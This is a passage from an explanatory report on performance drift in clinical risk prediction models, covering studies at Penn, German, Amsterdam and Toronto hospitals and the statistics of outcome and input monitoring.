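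Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, examined 237,336 appointments at 18 clinics in 2019 and 2020. They compared the months before the pandemic with the later pandemic months, leaving out March to May 2020, when clinics and patients were still adjusting.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
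|---|---|---|
| Appointments flagged | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Deaths within six months | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Appointments with no preceding blood test | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Telemedicine appointments | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Share of deaths identified, first appointment | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Share of deaths identified, random appointment | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Part of the fall from 58.8% to 42.3% may come from the choice of patients. For this comparison, Parikh and colleagues used patients who appeared in only one of the two periods, so everyone in the later group had gone without an appointment from January 2019 to February 2020, and many were presumably new to the clinics. The earlier group could include long-standing patients with months of tests on file. New patients have less data, and the model gives low scores to patients without blood tests, so it might have missed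 more deaths in the later group even without a pandemic. The results for a random appointment fit this explanation. The model identified more deaths in both periods, and the gap narrowed from 16.5 points to 11.7.

Missing blood tests are still a convincing explanation for the decline. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for patients with a preceding test and 1.5% for those without. The middle half of the scores without a test lay between 1.2% and 1.4%, so the model barely distinguished between these patients. Measured by entropy, these are among the model's most confident predictions, although they rest on the least information. This weakness predates the pandemic. Almost 18% of appointments already had no preceding test in 2019 and early 2020, and the pandemic added more.

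The extra appointments without tests explain only about two fifths of the fall in average predicted risk. The rest comes from patients who did have tests, whose average score fell from about 16% to 14%. Some of that reduction may have been correct, since slightly fewer patients died. Telemedicine is a weaker explanation, because its patients had an average score of 10.3%, not far below the 11.2% for patients who came in person.

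By the end of 2020 the scores had begun to return to normal. The abstract of the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not decline markedly. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Prompts that clinicians did not get

Neither version of the Penn study gives a count of missed conversations. Parikh told reporters that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to talk with patients who needed the discussion (KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*). The article also describes the model as 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, but the share of deaths it identified fell by 16.5 points. The 7-point figure resembles the fall in flagged appointments.

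Parikh's "hundreds" is plausible. The clinics saw 21,961 patients in the later period. If 6.4% of them died within six months, that is about 1,400 deaths, and a fall of 16.5 points means the model failed to flag about 230 more of those patients.

Most prompts don't lead to a conversation, so far fewer conversations would have been lost at any one round of appointments. In an earlier trial at the same clinics, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), clinicians held the conversation at 15.2% of high-risk appointments with the prompts and 3.6% without them. The longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, found 13.5% and 3.4%. At the earlier trial's difference of 11.6 points, 230 patients would have lost about 27 conversations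 if each missed one prompt, and more if the model missed the same patients repeatedly.

### Six models that mostly held up

Researchers are more likely to write about a model that failed, so the veterans' score and the Penn model don't show how common decline is. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) offer a partial check in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They trained separate models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury for two German hospitals, a community hospital (M) and one that specializes in heart disease and diabetes (H). They used older records for training, then tested the models year by year through 2021.

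| Hospital and outcome | Test years | AUROC, first and last year | Patients with the outcome | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, kidney injury | 2018–2021 | 0.91, 0.91 | 14.6%, 17.6% | 22.4%, 26.6% |
| M, delirium | 2018–2021 | 0.98, 0.96 | 2.2%, 2.6% | 10.8%, 15.4% |
| M, sepsis | 2018–2021 | 0.96, 0.96 | 1.7%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 17.2% |
| H, kidney injury | 2019–2021 | 0.91, 0.91 | 25.2%, 25.6% | 32.7%, 32.8% |
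| H, delirium | 2019–2021 | 0.95, 0.94 | 3.3%, 2.9% | 20.6%, 20.5% |
| H, sepsis | 2019–2021 | 0.97, 0.98 | 3.7%, 3.9% | 12.8%, 12.8% |

No AUROC differed significantly between any two years, and at hospital H the alerts stayed level through the pandemic. Models evidently do not always decline over three or four years, even when those years include a major disruption.

Hospital M's sepsis model did get worse in a way that staff would have noticed, with alerts rising by 45% while sepsis remained equally common. Even if the model had caught every case, only 14% of patients with an alert would have had sepsis in 2018, and 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before COVID-19. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the likely cause is that patients' records were getting longer, which gave the model more observations to react to. This seems to be the reverse of what happened at Penn, where thinner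 records lowered the scores. *Validation is not enough* (2026) similarly reports that in several deployed systems, loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with patients' demographics.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models had stayed equally useful, because their net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false ones at a discount that depends on the alert threshold *t*:

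$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Hospital M's sepsis threshold was 2.67%, at which one detected case offsets about 36 false alarms. Five extra false alarms per 100 patients therefore lower net benefit by only as much as missing 0.14 cases would. That weighting may be reasonable for catching sepsis, but it means that net benefit changes little under the sort of alert overload that led Michigan to pause its model.

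Calibration also shifted for delirium and sepsis at hospital M and slightly for sepsis at hospital H, but not for kidney injury. The researchers identified kidney injury from laboratory values but delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, so changes in coding habits may explain the difference.

The reassuring AUROCs also have limits. Discharge codes do not show when a condition began, so the researchers evaluated predictions at the end of the stay, when the record may already contain signs of the diagnosis, though they removed the most revealing inputs. Several of the researchers also work for Dedalus, a health software company.

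### Who noticed, and how late

| Models | First sign in the data | Publication | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, veterans' hospitals | Between 2003 and 2012 | 2017 | Researchers testing experimental models on old records |
| CAN score | Outcomes to March 2020 | August 2025 | University and VA researchers |
| Penn cancer model | Spring 2020 | March 2022, as a preprint | Researchers, most of them at Penn |
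| Six models in two German hospitals | 2019, in hospital M's alerts | December 2024 | Company researchers and hospital doctors, in a simulation |

The 90-day wait for outcomes caused only part of the delay for the CAN score. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023, almost three years after the largest fall became measurable, and published it two years and seven months later. They do not report whether VA staff had already noticed the change or what the VA did about it. Their team included people from the VA's Office of Quality and Patient Safety, so at least some staff knew before publication.

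KFF Health News attributes the discovery at Penn to a routine technical check. In their preprint, Parikh and colleagues do not mention such a check, or report when anyone at the clinics first saw the problem or whether clinicians were warned. The drop in flagged appointments was visible within months without any outcome data, but it gave clinicians no reason to complain.

Parikh, Amol Navathe and Jinbo Chen worked on both the Penn study and the veterans' study, so the discovery of both declines depended on overlapping teams choosing to check the models. Parikh told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor how well their models perform.

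## Why monitoring against outcomes takes months

A hospital that checks its models regularly can still take months to discover that one of them is failing a new group of patients. It has to wait for each patient's outcome, collect enough outcomes to rule out chance, and set an alarm threshold that avoids constant alerts. Then it has to work out which patients the problem affects and why. In the invented hospital below, detection alone takes about 20 weeks if staff know which group to watch, and nearly two years if they monitor all patients together.

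### Waiting for outcomes

The minimum delay depends on what the model predicts. A laboratory result usually arrives within hours or days, and a death in hospital is on record by the end of the stay. The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, and the Penn cancer model predicts deaths over 180 days. Suppose a clinic sees ten patients a week from a new group and needs outcomes for 200 of them. The 200th patient arrives in week 20, but if the outcome is death within 180 days, the clinic won't have all 200 outcomes until week 46. By then it will have seen 460 patients from the group.

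Monitoring also requires matching each outcome with the earlier prediction. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that does this automatically. The software stores every prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the features the model used. A small program written for each model, called a LabelExtractor, runs on a schedule and looks up the outcome once it exists. For a model of unplanned readmission, it would take the discharge time and check whether the patient returned within 30 days. A dashboard then shows the model's AUROC, calibration and other measures, both for all patients and by demographic group.

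Corbin and colleagues tried the system in silent mode with 12 models that predict laboratory results and found that performance on live patients differed from estimates based on old records. They recommend using the live figures to decide whether to deploy a model.

Collecting outcomes automatically saves staff a lot of work, but a 30-day outcome still takes 30 days. Automatic collection can also miss outcomes that occur elsewhere. Davis and colleagues, who tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt, note that they may have undercounted readmissions because some patients could have gone to a different hospital. If more patients started doing so, the model would appear to overestimate risk even if nothing else had changed.

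### How many patients a check takes

Suppose a hospital admits 50 patients a week, and 10 of them belong to a new group. The model predicts an average mortality of 13% for everyone. This is correct for the familiar patients, but 20% of the new group die. The number of patients needed to detect the difference is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

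Here *p*₀ is the predicted mortality and *p*₁ is the actual mortality. The value of *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm in 5% of checks when the predictions are correct. The value of *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For the new group alone, this gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.336 + 0.84 \times 0.400)^2}{0.07^2} \approx 200$$

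| Patients monitored | Predicted mortality | Actual mortality | Patients needed | Weeks | New-group patients treated by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group alone | 13% | 20% | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone together | 13% | 14.4% | 4,650 | 93 | 930 |

Including the familiar patients dilutes the difference from 7 percentage points to 1.4. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many patients. The hospital admits five times as many patients overall as it does from the new group, so the wait is about five times as long as it would be for the new group alone.

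Even the quicker check comes late for many patients. In 20 weeks, about 40 of the 200 new patients die, whereas the model predicted 26. The check also has a one in five chance of missing the difference.

A fall in the AUROC takes about as long to detect. In the emergency admissions experiment, most of the models fell from about 0.85 to somewhere between 0.71 and 0.75. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error of an AUROC of *A*, calculated from *m* patients who died and *n* who survived:

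$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

With 250 patients, 32 of whom die, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.044 when the AUROC is 0.85 and 0.053 when it is 0.72. The smallest fall from 0.85 that a test at the 5% significance level would detect with 80% power is about 0.13 (1.96 × 0.044 + 0.84 × 0.053), which would bring the AUROC to 0.72. At ten patients a week, it takes 25 weeks to reach 250 patients.

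The number of deaths largely determines the wait. In this example, doubling the number of survivors would reduce the standard error at 0.85 only from 0.044 to 0.043, while doubling the number of deaths would reduce it to 0.032. Monitoring a rare outcome therefore takes a long time even in a busy hospital.

These calculations assume that the hospital knows exactly how well the model performed before and checks it only once, at a time chosen in advance. In practice, a hospital checks repeatedly because it doesn't know when a new group of patients will arrive.

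### Repeated checks and control charts

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one check but not for a monthly routine. If the model is working perfectly and each month's patients are tested separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly checks it is 93%. If staff instead retest all patients to date, each check shares most of its patients with the one before, so the chance still grows, but more slowly. A hospital that tracked three measures for each of 20 models would make 720 monthly checks a year and could expect about 36 false alarms, enough that staff would soon stop investigating them.

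Control charts, which come from factory quality control, reduce false alarms by using wider limits. The usual chart plots a measure each month, with a line at its average and limits three standard deviations above and below. If the results follow a bell curve, a stable process crosses those limits in about 0.27% of checks, so the 720 checks would produce about two false alarms a year. For a chart of single monthly values, the limits are

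$$\bar{x} \pm 2.66 \times \overline{MR}$$

where *x̄* is the average of the monthly values and the second term contains the average moving range, the typical difference between one month and the next. Using month-to-month differences keeps the limits from widening much when the measure drifts slowly.

Wider limits also make real problems slower to detect. In the invented hospital, 40 patients from the new group arrive every four weeks, and the model predicts 5.2 deaths among them. The upper limit is 11.6, so 12 deaths set off the alarm. If mortality is really 20%, the chance of 12 or more deaths in any four-week period is 9%, and the alarm takes 46 weeks on average. In return, a correct model would cause a false alarm only about once in 20 years.

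A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it carries small excesses forward from one patient to the next. To detect a rise in mortality from 13% to 20%, the chart adds ln(0.20/0.13), or 0.43, for each death and subtracts 0.08 for each survivor, without letting the total drop below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen level. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate as the monthly chart would take about 22 weeks to detect this rise, less than half as long. But the hospital would have to choose in advance which group to follow and how large a rise to look for.

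### The Amsterdam blood culture tool

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) used control charts on a model at Amsterdam's university hospitals. The model predicts whether a blood culture taken in the emergency department will be positive for bacteria, so that doctors can avoid cultures for patients at low risk. The model ran in silent mode from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 visits, 13.4% of which had a positive culture.

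The AUROC averaged 0.78, with monthly values from 0.68 to 0.86. None crossed the control limits, and neither did two other performance measures. Schinkel and colleagues concluded that the model was robust to changing environments and did not need recalibration.

The charts are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The hospitals had about 253 visits a month, 34 of them with a positive culture, almost the same numbers as in the AUROC example above. At an AUROC of 0.78, the standard error for one month is about 0.05, so most monthly values would fall between 0.68 and 0.88 by chance alone. That range covers nearly all the observed variation. A lower limit set three standard errors below 0.78 would be about 0.63. If the true AUROC had dropped to 0.72 and stayed there, a monthly value would have fallen below that limit only about once in 20 months.

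The average for the whole year, 0.78, has a standard error of only about 0.014 and is within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from the model's original tests. A large decline over the year as a whole is therefore unlikely.

Calibration is less certain, because Schinkel and colleagues took a stable Brier score of 0.10 as a sign that it was good. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. But it also depends on how well the model ranks patients by risk. A model that gave every patient a risk of 13.4% would score 0.116, not much worse than 0.10. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't show whether the predicted risks were accurate at the levels where doctors would use them.

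The study also included 328 patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. They made up about 27 visits a month. If their cultures were positive as often as other patients', they had fewer than four positive results a month. The model could have done badly on these patients without moving the overall AUROC outside its limits.

One chart, which tracked the share of patients admitted to hospital, did go outside its limits. The share fell during the year, which Schinkel and colleagues attribute largely to changing COVID-19 practice. A change in the patients was therefore easier to detect than any change in the model's performance.

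### Finding the group and the cause

The 20-week estimate assumes that staff already suspect the new group. If they don't, they can divide patients by characteristics such as age, ward and diagnosis and test every group, but this again raises the risk of false alarms. If they test 20 groups at the 5% level, they should expect one false alarm per round of checks. Testing each group at the 0.25% level would keep the overall rate near 5%, but detecting the same rise in mortality would then take about 370 patients from the new group instead of 200, or 37 weeks instead of 20. Staff still couldn't test the new group separately if no field in the record identified it.

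Hospitals could also pool their data. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organizations might monitor models together through health information exchanges, the networks hospitals use to share records. Five hospitals that each see ten patients a week from the new group would together reach 200 in four weeks. Pooling works only if the new patients are similar at all five hospitals and the model makes the same error about them.

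After an alarm shows that something has changed, staff still have to find out what. This can be hard, as it was with Vanderbilt's readmission model, LACE+. Researchers developed the model on patients in Ontario, and Vanderbilt recalibrated it to its own patients and used it to judge the quality of care. For each month from January 2018 to March 2022, Davis and colleagues divided the number of readmissions by the number the model predicted. The ratio moved up and down without a trend for two and a half years, but it may have begun to fall in the last year.

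A falling ratio of observed to predicted readmissions could mean either that care had improved or that the model had begun to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrated the model to bring the ratio back to 1, it would erase the evidence of any real improvement. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend that models for comparing quality be maintained at the regional or national level, so that local changes still show up, and that models for treating individual patients be kept accurate locally.

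The ratio can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model overestimates the risk for healthy patients and underestimates it for sick ones by the same number of readmissions, the ratio is still 1.

The sevenfold rise in the Vanderbilt suicide model's screening numbers was easier to interpret, because staff knew when the hospital had extended the model to more patients. A change that large is also visible without a control chart. A moderate decline with no known starting date, like the one in the veterans' score, is a harder case.

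### When treatment changes the outcome

When an alert prompts treatment that saves a patient, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Researchers call this confounding by intervention, and it can make a good model appear to be failing.

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of death for 100 patients, whom it flags, and a 10% risk for another 900. Both figures are correct for patients treated without the model. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and earlier treatment prevents half the deaths among the flagged patients.

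| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged patients who die | 40% | 20% |
| Share of deaths the model flagged | 31% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The model is the same and 20 more people are alive, but every measure of its performance is worse. A data team that didn't know about the benefit might recalibrate the model and halve the flagged patients' predicted risk to 20%. If the alert threshold were 30%, the alerts would stop and the 20 deaths would no longer be prevented. Davis and colleagues warn that updates based on such data may remove useful signals.

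Treatment can also hide a model's errors. Suppose a model predicts 13% mortality for a group whose risk under usual care is 20%. If nurses notice that these patients are deteriorating and treat them early, mortality may fall to 13%. The predictions then look well calibrated, although the model contributed nothing to the improvement and would still underestimate the risk on a ward with fewer nurses.

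More worryingly, a wrong prediction may cause the outcome it predicted. If a model greatly overestimates a patient's risk of death, doctors may decide that intensive treatment is futile and stop it. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. More monitoring against outcomes would only add to the apparent evidence that the model works.

Silent mode avoids these problems. For instance, reactions to the predictions could not have affected the Amsterdam results. But a hospital can't use silent mode to monitor a model that clinicians are already using to treat patients.

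The Stanford software can randomly withhold a model's output from some patients. Corbin and colleagues added this feature to measure whether a model benefits patients, but a hospital could also use those patients' outcomes to check how accurate the model still is. They consider randomization suitable only when nobody knows whether the model helps, which is hard to claim once a hospital has decided to rely on it. Randomization is also slow, because a hospital that withheld the output from one patient in ten would take about 200 weeks to collect the 200 patients needed from the new group.

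Another method compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups have nearly the same risk, but only patients above the threshold get an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably an effect of the alerts. This method requires no randomization, but it measures the effect only near the threshold and gives little information about patients with very high scores, for whom the alerts may matter most.

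Researchers can also record whether clinicians followed each alert and adjust for that. The adjustment is reliable only if the researchers have measured everything that influenced both the clinician's decision and the outcome. A doctor who acts on an alert because the patient looks grey and confused is using information that may not be in the record. Davis and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved and call for new methods to distinguish dataset shift from the effects of a model's success.

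### Labelling with language models

For some models, the slow step is deciding what the outcome was. A death is easy to count, but a doctor may have to read a report to tell whether a patient had a stroke or a bleed. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, tested whether language models could read the reports instead. They monitored a tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It is not a risk score, but the labelling problem is similar.

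Researchers gave nine language models the radiologists' conclusions from reports on 29,766 head scans at 14 hospitals, and asked each model whether each report described acute bleeding. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports and judged 236 of them, or 14%, too incomplete or ambiguous to classify, for example because a report said only that nothing had changed since the last scan. On the remaining 1,490, the best language models reached an AUROC of 0.78. One of these, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, correctly classified 85% of the reports that described bleeding and 72% of those that didn't. The models often mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull.

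These figures underestimate how well the language models would do on ordinary reports, because the reviewers concentrated on scans where the language models and the detection tool disagreed. Flanders and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rohren and colleagues in which GPT-4o made one error in 200 reports. All 200 reports were for scans that a detection tool had marked as positive, so they were probably an easier sample.

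Labelling errors can add more time than automation saves. If a labeller as accurate as Llama 3.3 was on the reviewed reports determined who had died in the invented hospital, the apparent difference between predicted and actual mortality would shrink from 7 points to 4. Detecting that difference would take about 1,140 patients from the new group, or more than two years, even if the hospital allowed for the labeller's error rates. A language model would not help with an outcome that is already in the record, such as death. For sepsis or bleeding, the time saved depends on how accurate the labels are.

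The choice of language model also affects how well the monitored tool appears to perform. Flanders and colleagues measured the bleeding detector's agreement with the labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.57 when the nine language models voted on the labels and 0.52 when GPT-4o labelled the reports alone. Replacing the labelling model could therefore look like performance drift, just as switching sepsis definitions could. The radiologists had also seen the detector's result before they wrote their reports, so the reports were not a fully independent check.

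### How many hospitals monitor their models

About half of US hospitals that use predictive models monitor most of them after deployment. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) report this estimate in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, using a 2024 national survey. It is based on the 1,752 responding hospitals that used predictive models, weighted to represent the whole country.

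| Check on the hospital's own patients | Hospitals that did this for most or all models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

Only about half of the hospitals contacted answered the survey, and they were describing their own practices, so the true figures could well be lower. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of hospitals in the 2025 round of the survey used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. That analysis covers which tools hospitals use and who supplies them, so the 2024 figures remain more useful on monitoring.

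The 53.3% is also a poor guide to how quickly a hospital would detect a problem, since it could include both a hospital with monthly control charts for separate patient groups and one that checks an overall AUROC once a year. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026, mostly about testing before deployment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool worked in the daily routine, while others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time. Price adds in a law review article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, that poor performance on a specific group falls outside the regular systems for reporting errors. Even if one hospital finds such a problem, it has no obvious way to warn others that use the same model.

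## Looking for change without waiting for outcomes: chest X-rays, Toronto hospitals and Clalit

A hospital has its patients' ages, blood tests and diagnoses long before it knows their outcomes. An input monitor is software that compares these data with those of earlier patients, so it can raise an alarm without waiting for outcomes. Researchers and hospitals have used input monitors to detect real changes, including the first COVID-19 wave and a switch to a new laboratory test kit. But a monitor can need data from hundreds or thousands of patients to detect a change, and an alarm doesn't show whether the model's predictions have got worse.

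### How an input monitor works

Staff first choose a reference period, such as the years that supplied the training data or the first months of use. They summarize each patient's data, then use a statistical test to compare a recent window of patients with those from the reference period. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. If the p-value falls below a limit such as 0.05, the software raises an alarm.

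The simplest monitors test one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the cut-off at which the two sets differ most in the share of patients below it. If 60% of the reference patients and 50% of the recent ones have a lactate below 2, the gap at that cut-off is 10 percentage points. With *n* patients in each set, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

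*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023) reports that lactate and albumin differed significantly from the training data in a 2021 cohort but not in a 2023 cohort. It attributes the 2021 difference to COVID-19.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how quickly an input monitor could detect a change in the invented hospital from the previous section, where a new group makes up 10 of the 50 patients admitted each week. The new group is a fifth of all patients, so the overall gap is a fifth of the gap between new and familiar patients.

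| Gap between new and familiar patients | Overall gap | Patients needed in the recent window | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points (no overlap) | 20 points | 93 | 2 |
| 50 points | 10 points | 370 | 7 |
| 20 points | 4 points | 2,310 | 46 |

The input monitor is faster in every row than monitoring deaths among all patients together, which took 93 weeks in the same hospital. It still takes most of a year when the new group closely resembles the familiar patients. A longer reference period would shorten these times by up to half.

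Testing 91 features separately at a 5% limit would produce four or five false alarms per check, so many researchers use a single test of all the features together, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *k* measures how similar two patients are, from close to 1 for near-identical patients to close to 0 for very different ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within the reference set and within the recent set, and the last term subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 1.04 = 0.14. To find the p-value, the software pools the patients from both sets, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result each time. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give 0.14 or more, the p-value is about 0.012.

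Like the CALD monitor described earlier, these tests evaluate a batch of patients, so a nurse can't use an alarm to decide whether to trust a particular patient's score. But if the share of patients over 80 doubles, a batch test can detect the change even though the model's training data included many patients like each of them. A detector that scores one patient at a time might miss it.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

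In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested input monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults. The 2016 to 2020 images came from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network classified each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Monitoring such a classifier raises the same problem as monitoring a risk score.

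The researchers compared three detectors. One used an autoencoder to compress each image into 512 numbers. Another, called black box shift detection, used only the classifier's 14 predictions for each image. The third combined the two. All three then applied the MMD test, and none required the correct diagnoses.

Kore and colleagues simulated monitoring during the pandemic by comparing 500 images drawn from a 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, leaving a 30-day gap between the two. The combined detector registered both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

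The stable AUROC is only limited reassurance. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC does not measure whether the classifier could recognize it. The labels used as correct answers also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels unreliable. The alarm cannot be attributed to COVID-19 pneumonia alone, because patients with other illnesses stayed away from the hospitals at the same time.

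The design can also miss slow changes. Because the reference period moves forward with the recent one, a slow change may never produce a large enough difference between the two, and a lasting change soon becomes part of the reference. A fixed reference period would catch slow drift, but after every permanent change the alarm would continue until staff chose a new reference.

### Which changes the detectors found

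Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by replacing between 5% and 50% of a set of 4,000 images with images from a single group, such as men or inpatients. They then compared the altered set with 4,000 ordinary images. The combined detector picked up the shift when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% when the replacements came from inpatients or patients aged 65 and over.

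These percentages exaggerate the difference in sensitivity. Replacing random images with images of older patients often swaps one older patient for another, so the group's share rises by less than the percentage replaced. The table gives the actual rise, estimated using each group's usual share.

| Group | Usual share | Images replaced | New share | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% | 5 points |
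| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73% | 11 points |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% | 13 points |

The detector was therefore two or three times as sensitive to young patients, rather than six. Kore and colleagues could not explain the remaining differences. Rarity alone doesn't account for them, because outpatients were rarer than inpatients, yet the detectors found increases in inpatients more easily. The researchers worry that a monitor might protect some groups better than others.

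Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however many men Kore and colleagues added. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the images with X-rays of men, which would raise the share of men to 70% if they were originally half of the patients. The pandemic must have changed the X-rays much more than this, since 500 images were enough to detect it.

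Kore and colleagues say that collecting 4,000 X-rays might take days at a large provider and months at a smaller one. Their dataset averages almost exactly 4,000 usable images a month, so even this three-site system would have needed about a month to fill one window.

### Drift without a fall in performance

Overall performance also stayed fairly stable in most of the artificial shifts. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of images from either of two hospital sites, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, though the results for individual findings changed more. They conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. They are right, but a hospital mainly wants to know whether its model still works, and an alarm about a harmless shift takes up staff time.

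Their better argument is that an input monitor can show when a performance check has become unreliable. Suppose a hospital checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, because that was once the mix of its patients. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 25% of women, so the measured error rate is 9.7%. If the hospital's patients later become 90% women, the true error rate rises to 23.3%, but the monthly check still gives 9.7%. An input monitor would show that the sample no longer matches the patients. (The example is from Kore and colleagues, with the figures adjusted so that they add up.)

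Staff can also use an alarm to decide when to collect new labels. If doctors have to review images by hand to measure accuracy, a hospital could save the full review for periods when the inputs have changed.

### Seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues applied the same approach to a clinical prediction model, using the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network used 91 features, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict whether each patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers first compared several detectors on data they had altered by adding noise or swapping features. The best detector was an MMD test on the model's predictions, which requires no outcomes from the new patients.

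They then simulated changes that a hospital might meet, and checked afterwards whether the model had become less accurate.

| Change | Alarm | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over, rose by 0.07 for younger ones |
| From academic to community hospitals | No | The model transferred well |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions | Yes | Lower overall performance |
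| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.26 for nervous system diseases and 0.12 for respiratory diseases |
| Fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No | None reported |

The detector did not respond to a difference in patients' sex. Among age groups under 65, the shift was larger for younger patients. The detector raised no alarm over the pandemic period as a whole, but a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* dates both the BNP and D-dimer changes to 2015 in one passage and to around 2018 in another.

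Models trained at academic hospitals may have transferred better because they had more data. The academic hospitals supplied more than twice as many patient encounters as the community hospitals. Subasri and colleagues suggest other reasons, including more nursing home patients at the community hospitals and differences between city and suburb.

The losses for individual diseases are less certain than they appear. The researchers looked at many groups of patients, some of them small. Their margins of error cover the variation between five training runs with different random starting weights, but not the chance variation in which patients were in each group. Even so, the BNP and D-dimer results support the idea that a change in how doctors order tests can harm a model, as missing blood tests did at the Penn cancer clinics.

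The troponin upgrade may have triggered no alarm because the detector monitored the model's predictions. If the model gave troponin little weight, even a large change in troponin results would have barely changed the predicted risks. Such a detector automatically filters out many harmless changes, but it can also miss an unfamiliar group of patients if the model predicts ordinary-looking risks for them, which is the worst case for an overconfident model.

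Such a monitor may also be slow at a single hospital. Subasri and colleagues got the best results from model updating when each test used 1,000 encounters. Their dataset averages about 37 patients a day across seven hospitals, or about five at each. At that rate, it would take about four weeks to collect 1,000 patients from all seven hospitals, but more than six months from an average one.

### What retraining recovered

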